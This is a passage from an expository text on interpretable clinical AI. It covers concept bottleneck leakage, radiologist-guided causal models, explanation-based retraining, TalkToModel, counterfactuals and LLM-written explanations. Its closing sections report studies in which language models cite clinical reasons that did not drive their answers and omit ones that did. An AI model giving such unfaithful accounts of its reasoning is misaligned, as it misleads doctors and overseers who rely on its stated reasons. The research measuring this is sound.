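Joint training encourages leakage, because any extra information in the scores reduces the error in the final answer. When Koh and colleagues put very little weight on the findings (λ = 0.01), correcting the findings made the knee grades slightly worse. But leakage can happen even if the first network is trained without the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained a network to score each image for "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then used those two scores to tell odd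 digits from even ones. The true answer to both questions was always no, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

The reason is that the scores are probabilities. Two images may both be very unlikely to be a 4, but one looks more like a 4 than the other, and that resemblance is a clue to which digit it is. Mahinpei and colleagues give a medical example from Parkinson's disease, where a model's score for "increased tremors" may predict the disease well even if tremors themselves don't.

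*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true findings, 0)

For the digits, that is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. A hospital could estimate the same quantity on X-rays whose findings radiologists have already recorded. A surplus is a clear warning of leakage, but a value of zero doesn't rule it out, because leaked information could be making up for mistakes in the findings.

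The obvious way to prevent leakage is to round every score to yes or no and train the second network on true findings only. Parisini and colleagues say such a model can't leak, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident about rounding because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no features could capture a lot about an image. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández Lobato and Ortega, 2025) instead adds a training term that pushes each score to hold only information about its own finding. Strictly preventing leakage is a problem when the list of findings is incomplete, as it usually is. If the spread of the cancer isn't on the list and can't leak in, the model has to recommend treatment without that information.

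### When a correct correction does harm

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues that some leakage is necessary and can be benign. Roughly, corrections should still work if overwriting a finding doesn't erase the leaked information, and if information about each finding stays in that finding's own representation. One way to encourage this is to train the model to predict accurately after someone has corrected every finding.

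In practice, a doctor corrects only the two or three findings that look wrong. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied such partial corrections in models with an extra, unnamed channel for whatever the findings miss. They prove that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions hold arbitrarily closely. This can happen because the second network has learned how the findings and the unnamed channel usually go together, including their mistakes, and a correction changes only the findings.

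They then trained models on bird photographs with 50 features each and corrected the features one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the remedy of training for full correction, the models ended up slightly better once all 50 features were right. But on 91.2% of the orders, they were worse at some point on the way than with no correction at all. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for each step that makes things worse:

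penalty = average of max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

This reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

The 91.2% includes any increase in the average error, however small, and the worst increase along a typical order was only 0.0054, or 0.0004 with the penalty. But these are averages over many photographs, so the error on some individual photographs may have risen much more. The simulated corrections also contained no mistakes. For a clinical model, I would want the same test with real corrections, counted patient by patient, before telling doctors that fixing an obvious error is always safe.

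### Findings linked to diseases by a radiologist

In a standard bottleneck model, the second network can combine the findings in any way. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) restricts it with a causal graph. In the paper's model, XpertCausal, the arrows run from diseases to findings because diseases cause findings, as when pneumonia causes hazy patches on an X-ray.

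The model has 11 findings and six labels, one of which is "no relevant finding". A radiologist filled in a matrix of the 66 finding-label pairs, marking 10 links as strong and 11 as weak and leaving 45 cells blank. Training can adjust the strength of the marked links but can't create a link in a blank cell.

Each disease that is present gets its own chance to produce a finding:

P(finding k | diseases) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) · Π (1 − ηⱼₖ)

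Here ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from disease j to finding k, the product runs over the diseases that are present, and λₖ is the chance that the finding appears when none of them is present. If consolidation has λ = 0.05 and a link of 0.7 from pneumonia, the chance of consolidation is 5% without pneumonia and 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 71.5% with it.

To make a diagnosis, the model uses Bayes' rule to work back from findings to diseases. If 20% of patients have pneumonia and this patient definitely has consolidation, the probability of pneumonia is 0.2 × 0.715 / (0.2 × 0.715 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 78%. The real model does this for every combination of diseases at once, using the first network's probabilities for all 11 findings.

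Rafferty and colleagues used 40,083 chest X-rays to compare XpertCausal with three other models. The first had the same structure but could learn any link. The second, XpertXAI, fed the findings into a decision tree, and the third was an ordinary network that did not use findings. The right-hand columns show the average strength of the links that the radiologist had marked as strong, weak or absent.

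| | AUC | Calibration error | Strong | Weak | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.008 | 0.727 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Same model, free links | 0.763 | 0.010 | 0.578 | 0.308 | 0.092 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.025 | | | |
| Ordinary network | 0.683 | 0.038 | | | |

The ordinary network's AUC looks suspiciously low. A network of the same design detected enlarged hearts on these X-rays with an AUC of 0.865, and an enlarged heart is the radiologist's one strong sign of cardiac failure. The comparison between the first two rows is fairer, and there the matrix added 0.034. Some of that gain may come from the labels, because software extracted both findings and diseases from the same written reports, using phrase lists that a radiologist had curated. "Infection", for example, counts as a finding that points to pneumonia, which gives an advantage to a matrix based on similar definitions.

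Rafferty and colleagues call the comparison of link strengths "graph faithfulness". In the terms used here, it measures plausibility, because it compares the links with a radiologist's opinion, not with the model's behavior. The constraint produced the zero in the last column, so that zero isn't a finding. The links are faithful because the model computes its diagnoses from them. The free model's links are just as faithful, including a link of 0.463 from pneumothorax to "unremarkable".

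The link between pneumothorax and "unremarkable" is odd, since a collapsed lung doesn't make an X-ray unremarkable. But a report can mention a pneumothorax and then call the heart unremarkable, and software that matches phrases might record both. If so, the free model's link reflects a fault in the data, and the matrix removes the link without fixing the fault.

Still, an expert can change a model this way, since deleting a link changes the diagnoses as well as the explanation. Having fewer links may also reduce leakage, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* argues for structured models in general. Rafferty and colleagues don't report testing this, or what happens when a doctor overwrites a finding.

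### Marking what the model should ignore

Most image networks have no list of findings to correct. In explanatory interactive learning, the user corrects the explanation instead, and the developers use that correction to retrain the model. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, review many versions. In the best known, from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, the user marks the parts of an image that should not matter, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to them:

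L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [ Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ ]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. The last term keeps the weights θ small. In the new middle term, Aₙ_d is 1 if the user marked pixel d of image n and 0 otherwise, so only marked pixels contribute. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities respond to pixel d. A marked pixel with a derivative of 0.3 adds 0.09λ₁ to the loss.

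Ross and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. After the researchers marked the squares and retrained the network, it did as well as one trained on digits without squares, which got 96% right.

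Their closest experiment to a medical test used tabular data instead of images. They added four measurements of iris flowers to 30 features from a breast cancer dataset, so that the flower species revealed the diagnosis. Removing the flower measurements at test time cut accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference when the model had been trained with the penalty. LIME had identified only one important feature, which wasn't a flower measurement, so a doctor relying on LIME wouldn't have known what to mark.

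### Has the shortcut gone, or only its trace?

The penalty acts on gradients, which only measure the effect of small changes. Suppose a hospital's tag on an X-ray has brightness t, where 0 means no tag and 1 means a full tag. The tag adds 3(3t² − 2t³) to the log-odds of disease. The slope of this term is zero at t = 0 and t = 1. Every training image has one of those two values, so the penalty is zero and a gradient heat map shows nothing at the tag. But adding the tag still raises the log-odds by 3, which can raise a patient's predicted risk from 12% to 73%.

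The formula has another gap when there are only two classes. The middle term then equals the sensitivity of the log-odds multiplied by (1 − 2p), where p is the predicted risk. This is zero at a risk of 50%, so the penalty is weakest for borderline patients. A network won't necessarily exploit either gap, and the digit network evidently didn't, but a clean heat map can't rule it out, because the training has optimised what the map displays.

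The network may also switch to a different shortcut. If the tagged X-rays come from a machine with higher contrast, the network can still use the contrast after an annotator marks the tag, and the annotator can't mark the contrast without also marking the lungs.

Two experiments can tell these outcomes apart. The first is Adebayo and colleagues' test of adding the tag to other patients' X-rays. The second tests the network at a hospital where neither the tag nor the machine predicts the disease. With invented results:

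| After retraining | Gradient at the tag | Answers changed by adding the tag | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut removed | Near zero | 4% | 80% |
| Only its trace removed | Near zero | 90% | 60% |
| Network switched to contrast | Near zero | 4% | 60% |

The heat map looks the same in all three rows. Ross and colleagues' digit test is a version of the first experiment and is good evidence that the penalty removed the shortcut there. However, they planted that shortcut themselves and knew exactly where it was, and they didn't try the method on medical images.

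Accuracy is also of little help in choosing λ₁. If the validation images contain the same tag, the network that relies on it most will score best. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

### What the feedback costs

Correcting a model can require little marking. On a set of tiny artificial images, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, to move a network from one rule to another. When they included marked examples in every training batch, 50 were enough. If a tag always sits in the same corner, a single mark could be copied to every film.

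Findings take more work, because someone has to label them on every training image. Koh and colleagues point out that needing fewer images can partly offset this work, since their sequential knee model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the X-rays. XpertCausal needed 11 findings for each of 40,083 X-rays, or about 441,000 labels. Rafferty and colleagues call that kind of annotation expensive and slow, without giving a figure, and avoided it by extracting the labels from reports. The 66-cell matrix took far less work, but it came from a single radiologist, so nobody knows how much a second one would have changed.

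Making these corrections reliable is harder. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict ban because people's marks may be imprecise. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle, endorsed by Teso and colleagues, that a system should always honour feedback, since users who feel ignored may stop giving it. A doctor who marks a corner and later finds the network still using it has some reason to stop marking images.

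The doctor also has to notice the problem before she can mark it, and many clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues followed a biased model even when its heat map highlighted the bones. Ross and colleagues partly address this by training several networks that rely on different features. They train one network, then train another with a penalty on large gradients where the first network's were largest, and repeat. On the digits, the second network already ignored the grey squares without anyone marking them, although some later networks relied on them again. The doctor then chooses between networks, which may be easier than spotting a fault in one, but she would still need results from another hospital to choose well.

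## Questioning a disease prediction model in conversation

A doctor can't correct a model's shortcut until she notices it. She can look for problems by asking which patients the model gets wrong, or what it would predict if a blood result were different. Dashboards can answer such questions, but she has to know where to click. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes TalkToModel, a program that lets her type the question instead. It works with any classifier that takes rows of data. The paper's main example is a model that predicts diabetes from eight features, including age, blood glucose and body mass index (BMI).

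### From a question to an answer

Suppose the doctor asks what the model would predict for patients over 30 if their BMI were 10 points higher. TalkToModel answers in four steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a command built from about two dozen permitted operations. Here the command is roughly predict(change(filter(patients, age, 30, greater than), BMI, 10, increase)).
2. The program selects the patients over 30 and adds 10 to their BMI in the data.
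3. It runs the diabetes model on the altered data and counts the predictions.
4. It inserts the results into a ready-made sentence.

In the paper's example, the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients before the change and 69.9% after it. If the doctor then asks how important BMI is for "the over thirty group", the program finds the last filter used and reports that BMI ranks about third among the eight features. She can also ask where the model goes wrong. The program then fits a small decision tree to the model's errors and returns rules that describe where they occur. One rule covers 53 patients, and the model is wrong for 62.3% of them.

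The language model only translates questions into commands, so it cannot invent a result, but it can mistranslate. On 190 test questions about diabetes, the best version produced exactly the expected command 76.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 84.4% when the command had a familiar structure and 51.2% when it did not. The program blocks ungrammatical commands, but a grammatical command can still be the wrong one. If the translation dropped the age filter, the doctor would get a figure for patients of all ages. The reply states which group it covers, so a careful reader could catch this.

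### Choosing an explanation by its measured fidelity

When the doctor asks why the model made a prediction, the program has to choose an attribution method, and LIME and SHAP can give different lists. TalkToModel computes five candidates, four from LIME with different settings and one from Kernel SHAP. It then nudges the features that each candidate ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

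Fudge(k) = (1/N) Σₙ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ mₖ)|

Faith = Fudge(1) + Fudge(2) + … + Fudge(K)

Here f(x) is the predicted risk, mₖ selects the candidate's top k features, and εₙ is a small random nudge. The program averages over 10,000 nudges and sets K to half the number of features.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose K is 2, and one candidate ranks glucose and then BMI, while another ranks glucose and then age. Nudging glucose alone moves the predicted risk by 0.06 on average, glucose and BMI together by 0.09, and glucose and age together by 0.07. The candidates score 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15 and 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.13, so the doctor sees the list with BMI. If the scores differ by less than 0.01, the program shows the explanation that changes less when the patient's data change slightly.

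On the diabetes data, perturbing the half of the features ranked highest by the selected explanations changed the prediction by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.083 for SHAP and about 0.07 for LIME. This test closely resembles the one used to select the explanations, which makes the difference less impressive.

The selection test also favours one definition of importance. It would penalise SHAP for giving an exactly average glucose level a score of zero, although that score is correct by SHAP's definition. Because the program selects a method for each patient, two patients' lists may define importance differently. A doctor who wants to compare patients should ask for the same method each time, which TalkToModel allows.

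### Preference and understanding

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular point-and-click tool. They recruited 45 healthcare workers online, including doctors, pharmacists and dentists, nearly all of whom had at most read about machine learning. They also recruited 13 machine learning professionals. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model with each tool, in random order, and could choose "could not determine".

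| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

Healthcare workers correctly answered about 49% of all questions with the dashboard and 79% with TalkToModel (calculated by multiplying their two rows). The median time per question fell from 159 seconds to 76.

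In the best-known result, 73% of the healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future. The paper's abstract describes this as a preference over "existing systems", but the study tested only one. Preference did not reliably match performance. Every answer the professionals gave with TalkToModel was correct, yet only 54% said they would be more likely to use it. They were about equally confident in their answers with either tool, and one said they would rather look at the data themselves.

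Correct answers are better evidence than preferences, but they don't show that participants understood the model. Participants had to say, for example, whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49, or how many people the model wrongly predicted to have diabetes, and they could copy such answers from the screen. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that needed several clicks. The study shows that TalkToModel makes facts about a model much easier to find, but participants did not have to predict the model's output for a new patient or decide when to reject a prediction.

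There is some reason to worry about that last decision. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) found that users understood an AI system better, and trusted it more, with a conversational interface than with a dashboard. Users of both relied on the system too much, and a version with more capable language model agents made this worse. The healthcare workers' trust in TalkToModel also grew during the survey, and Slack and colleagues themselves warn of "a false sense of trust".

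Users can also lose track of which model they are asking about. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), one of five participants described the language model running the chat when asked to describe the prediction model. The participants recommended combining the chat and the dashboard in one tool. This seems sensible, since a chart would also have let the sceptical professional in the TalkToModel study look at the data.

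### "What if?" as an optimisation problem

With a "what if?" question, the doctor chooses the change and the model gives the result. A counterfactual explanation starts from the result she wants and looks for the smallest change that produces it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) writes the search as

minimise over x′, while raising λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

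where x is the real patient, x′ the altered one, and y′ the target risk. The search increases λ until the altered patient's risk is close enough to the target. Training a model adjusts its weights to fit the patients, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patient.

The distance d adds up the changes, each relative to how much the feature normally varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

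MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, or how far feature k typically lies from its median. The distance measure tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which makes the answers easier to read.

An imaginary model computes the log-odds of diabetes as 0.04 × (glucose − 140) + 0.1 × (BMI − 30). A man with a glucose of 165 mg/dL and a BMI of 35 has log-odds of 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, or a risk of 82%. What is the smallest change that would bring his risk to 50%, where the log-odds are 0?

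| Change | Size of change | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose from 165 to 127.5 | 37.5 | 20 | 1.9 |
| BMI from 35 to 20 | 15 | 4 | 3.8 |

Any mixture of the two falls between these distances, so the search changes glucose alone. The explanation is "if your glucose were 127.5, your risk would be 50%". This is true of the model, and anyone can check it by rerunning the model with that glucose value. But it doesn't mention BMI, which supplied a third of his log-odds. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* similarly warns that a model may depend on race even when a counterfactual leaves race unchanged, although a counterfactual that changes race does show that the model depends on it.

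Showing several counterfactuals partly solves the problem. TalkToModel uses DiCE, a method from Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives its objective for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ as

minimise (1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

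The first term is small when the counterfactuals reach the desired outcome, the second keeps them close to the patient, and the third favors counterfactuals that differ from each other. For the imaginary man, DiCE might return both rows of the table. He would at least learn from the BMI row that his weight affects the prediction, though reaching that BMI would mean losing 43% of his body weight. Mothilal and colleagues want counterfactuals to be feasible as well as diverse, but whether a change is feasible depends on the patient's circumstances, which the model doesn't include.

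### Patients who can't exist

Even a small change can describe an impossible patient. Blood acidity (pH), bicarbonate and carbon dioxide obey a fixed chemical relationship:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide))

A woman in intensive care has a bicarbonate of 12 mmol/L and a carbon dioxide pressure of 40 mmHg, so her pH is 6.1 + log₁₀(10) = 7.10, which is dangerously acidic. A hypothetical model puts her risk of death at 70%. The predicted log-odds of death fall by 0.1 for each extra mmol/L of bicarbonate and by 0.4 for each rise of 0.1 in pH. Her doctor asks what the risk would be if her bicarbonate were a normal 24 mmol/L.

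| | Bicarbonate | Carbon dioxide | pH | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patient | 12 | 40 | 7.10 | 70% |
| Only bicarbonate changed | 24 | 40 | 7.10 | 41% |
| pH changed to match | 24 | 40 | 7.40 | 17% |

No patient can have the values in the middle row, because a bicarbonate of 24 and a carbon dioxide of 40 require a pH of 7.40. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* keeps each variable within the range of the training data, but that wouldn't exclude this row, because each value occurs in some patient and only the combination is impossible.

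The 41% is still a faithful report of what the model computes for that input, but it isn't the answer to the doctor's question. The 17% isn't a forecast of what treatment would do either, because a bicarbonate infusion could correct her blood results without curing whatever made her blood acidic.

The 2017 paper acknowledges that it treats variables as independent. It justifies this partly on the grounds that accurate causal models are hard to build, and that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors, which may well affect one value at a time. It says that doctors choosing a treatment might need a causal model. In its diabetes example, one woman learns that her score would be 0.51 if her insulin two hours after a glucose test were 154.3 and her glucose were unchanged. That could help her spot a mistyped insulin result, but it is poor advice on lowering her risk.

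In conversation, a question about the model is easy to confuse with a request for medical advice. One question that Slack and colleagues wrote to test TalkToModel asks what patient 34 would "need to do" for the model to predict that diabetes is unlikely. This sounds like the latter, but the answer from DiCE is a set of changes to the patient's row of data that would change the model's prediction.

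Time also makes counterfactuals harder to use, because a patient can't change her past and treatments take effect gradually. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, argue that counterfactuals for clinical recommendations should describe a sustained treatment with a plausible causal effect, not just the smallest change that flips a prediction. They also find existing methods unreliable when measurements vary slightly, as measurements on a ward always do.

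### Language models that write the explanation

Newer systems let a language model write the explanation. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*. They used 2,353 intensive-care stays from the public eICU demo dataset, in which 8.1% of patients died. Their prediction model, made of many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.855.

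The study included 38 patients with low, medium and high predicted risks. In the standalone version, a small language model received the patient's data from the first 24 hours and the predicted risk, and wrote an explanation in a single step. In the pipeline, the same language model worked in four fixed steps, by interpreting the data, applying clinical guidelines, considering possible diagnoses, and then writing the explanation. Neither version received any information about how the prediction model had reached its answer, so the language model could only suggest why a patient like this might die, which is not necessarily why the prediction model gave that risk.

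Zhu and colleagues first searched the explanations for words that revealed the patient's outcome, such as "survived" or "expired". This kind of leakage is different from the leakage in concept bottleneck models. They removed one standalone explanation and none from the pipeline, but one case in 38 is not evidence of a difference between the two. The prompts did not include the outcome, so the removed explanation may have contained a guess or used one of the words without referring to the outcome.

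Only 14 of the patients also had SHAP scores, so the comparison rests on those:

| Average score (95% interval) | Standalone | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with top three SHAP features | 0.171 (0.075–0.279) | 0.077 (0.018–0.143) |
| Direction matches the predicted risk | 92.9% (78.6–100%) | 78.6% (57.1–100%) |
| Use of guidelines | 0.143 (0.071–0.238) | 0.762 (0.571–0.929) |
| Use of the patient's own values | 0.143 (0.029–0.300) | 0.236 (0.093–0.407) |
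| Clinical plausibility | 0.671 (0.571–0.764) | 0.700 (0.557–0.843) |

The only clear difference is in the use of guidelines, which is expected because the pipeline has a step for applying them. The 14-point gap in direction comes from 13 patients versus 11. No clinicians rated the explanations, and Zhu and colleagues describe their automated scores as proxies for clinical judgement.

The overlap score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If an explanation names three features and only one is in SHAP's top three, the score is 1/5 = 0.2. Half of the standalone explanations shared no features with SHAP's top three.

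These low scores suggest that the explanations often missed what drove the prediction, but the evidence is indirect. SHAP is itself a post-hoc explanation, and its ranking depends on choices such as how it fills in absent features. The top three features may rank only slightly above the fourth. Zhu and colleagues also had to match phrases in the text to the model's features using rules of thumb.

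A high overlap would be weak evidence too. Age, low oxygen and high lactate are well-known danger signs, so a language model could name them from general medical knowledge and match SHAP by coincidence. A useful comparison would be a fixed list of the features that matter most across all patients. Such a list might score well without explaining anyone's prediction, much as the average outline did in the tests of heat maps. The removal test would be more direct, and the researchers could run it easily because they have the prediction model.

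Lactate was among the model's most influential features, but it was missing for 81.5% of patients in the test data. The lack of a test could itself lower the predicted risk, much as a test at 3 a.m. raised it for the woman with pneumonia. A language model's account of the dangers of high lactate would not reveal this effect.

Zhu and colleagues recommend pairing written explanations with an attribution check. TalkToModel suggests a stricter approach, where the language model may describe only results that a program has computed from the prediction model.

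### Redefining the group of similar patients

*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026) argues that doctors would rather question the past cases behind a prediction than its features. In the proposed system, a network finds past patients who resemble the current one and reports what happened to them. The doctor might see that 78% of 412 similar patients developed kidney injury within 48 hours, instead of a risk score of 0.78. She could then ask how many of them had taken drugs that harm the kidneys. If the group were too small, the system would flag the prediction and leave the decision to her.

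The doctor could also change the group, for example by restricting it to patients with stage 3 kidney disease or worse. The system would filter the past patients again, recalculate the outcome rate, and record her change for later retraining. The network that represents each patient as a list of numbers would stay the same, so the new answer would take about as long as a database query.

If the outcome rate is the prediction, the group is a faithful explanation of it, because the rate is calculated only from those patients. It remains unclear why the network rated them as similar. The group's outcomes also reflect the care those patients received, so an asthmatic patient with pneumonia would still appear to be at low risk if similar patients had gone straight to intensive care. Zheng accepts that the groups show association, not causation.

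Letting doctors redefine the group can produce misleading rates. Suppose the restriction leaves 20 patients, 18 of whom had the injury. The rate rises to 90%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. A doctor who expects a high risk could also keep adding restrictions until the rate matched her expectation. The display should therefore show the original rate next to the new one, with the uncertainty of each.

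All the claimed benefits are untested. Zheng illustrates the idea with four clinical examples and lists five hypotheses for other researchers to test. One is that clinicians who see a group of similar patients will make better decisions about when to refer or defer than clinicians who see only a risk score. Zheng proposes testing this in a randomised study and says the hypothesis would be refuted if neither confidence nor decision quality improved.

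### Asking is not correcting

None of TalkToModel's operations alters the prediction model. Its "change" command edits patients' data, and a counterfactual search keeps the model's weights fixed. In the eICU study, replacing one prompt with four steps changed the text of the explanations but none of the predicted risks. In Zheng's proposal, by contrast, a doctor's edit changes the outcome rate she sees for her patient. The edit would affect other patients only if developers later used the recorded edits to retrain the part of the system that assigns patients to groups.

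If a doctor learns from TalkToModel that the diabetes model is wrong for most of a group of 53 patients, she can't fix the model in the conversation. She has to take the finding to the developers or use a model such as a GAM, whose curves she can edit herself.

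## Language models that explain their own clinical answers

In the eICU study, a language model explained the predictions of a different model without being told how that model worked. By contrast, when a doctor describes a patient to a chatbot and asks for a diagnosis, the same system produces both the answer and the reasons. Those reasons may not describe how the system reached its answer, though it is easy to read them that way.

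A language model's stated reasons may describe how it reached its answer, but nothing guarantees that they do. SHAP scores are calculated from the model, and a GAM's curves are the model, but a language model generates its reasons word by word, just as it generates the answer. Reasons written after the answer can't have caused it, but reasons written before it, known as a chain of thought, can affect it because the model's earlier words become part of its input. Even then, the question alone may already have determined the answer. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by changing the case and checking whether the answer changes.

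### Matching the reasons to their effects

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared the parts of a question that move a model's answer with the parts that its explanations mention. They call these parts concepts, which can be anything from a patient's blood pressure to her age. The method has four steps:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question.
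2. It rewrites the question for each concept, changing or removing that concept and leaving the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten question 50 times, with an explanation every time.
4. The second model reads the explanations and records which concepts they give as reasons.

Each concept C in a question x then gets two numbers, and the question gets one:

effect(C) = average over the changes to C of D_KL(answers after ‖ answers before)

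mention rate(C) = share of explanations, for the original and changed questions, that give C as a reason

faithfulness(x) = correlation between effect and mention rate across the concepts in x

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a model picks the first of two treatments 80% of the time, and removing a concept lowers this to 64%. The effect is 0.64 ln(0.64/0.80) + 0.36 ln(0.36/0.20) = 0.07. If the share fell to 44% instead, the effect would be 0.31. A faithfulness of 1 means mention rates rise in step with effects, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Most questions contain only a few concepts, so Matton and colleagues analyze all the questions jointly, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

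Their medical test used 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions. They only removed concepts and did not change them, because it is hard to say what effect a small change in a clinical measurement should have. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest at 0.50 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), followed by GPT-4o at 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The intervals overlap so much that the order means little.

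One question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, is alert and oriented, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose her long-term treatment from options such as cognitive behavioural therapy and in-patient psychiatric care.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
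|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Claude's explanations always cited the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and never cited her mental status, which had the largest effect of any concept. Its faithfulness on this question was −0.27, though the interval (−0.75 to 0.22) includes zero.

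The omission of mental status is the more serious mismatch, because a doctor who read the explanations would not have known that the answer depended on it. The mismatch on vital signs is less serious because an effect of 0.07 is small but not negligible, as the invented treatment choice shows. The vital signs may also matter more than their removal suggests, since the refusal of food and the talk of being fat point to the same diagnosis without them.

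Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes made editing mistakes and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. Thirty questions is also a small sample, and newer models have replaced the three they tested.

### Deleting one cited finding at a time

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, a preprint from September, used a simpler test on more questions. Six models each answered 150 MedQA questions and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers deleted each cited concept from the question in turn and asked again:

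score = cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer / all cited concepts

In the worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart, and her mother had taken lithium. Asked what further tests are most likely to find, GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits a genetic condition called DiGeorge syndrome.

| Concept cited | Answer after deletion |
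|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Same |
| Heart abnormalities | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Same |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

The score is 3/5 = 0.60, and Bolla and colleagues call the other two concepts post-hoc rationalisations. But it is hard to see what they could have deleted from the case for the last two rows. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own conclusion and isn't among the findings in the case as they print it, and low parathyroid hormone appears only as an answer option. If they deleted nothing, the model gave different answers to the same question.

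Across all models and questions, deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time, although the paper's scores for individual models average 25%. The answer changed 21.2% of the time when it was originally correct and 39.8% of the time when it was originally incorrect. Bolla and colleagues call this the correctness paradox, and suggest that a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut and then justify it in plausible clinical language.

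Their own data suggest a duller explanation. They also asked each question ten times with nothing deleted, and the answers varied.

| | Accuracy | Answers that differed with nothing deleted | Answers that changed after a deletion | Same, if first correct | Same, if first incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 8% | 25% | 23% | 35% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 17% | 28% | 20% | 50% |
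| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 8% | 33% | 30% | 52% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 9% | 13% | 9% | 41% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 4% | 23% | 21% | 36% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 27% | 28% | 25% | 32% |

(The second column is the share of runs that departed from the model's most common answer.)

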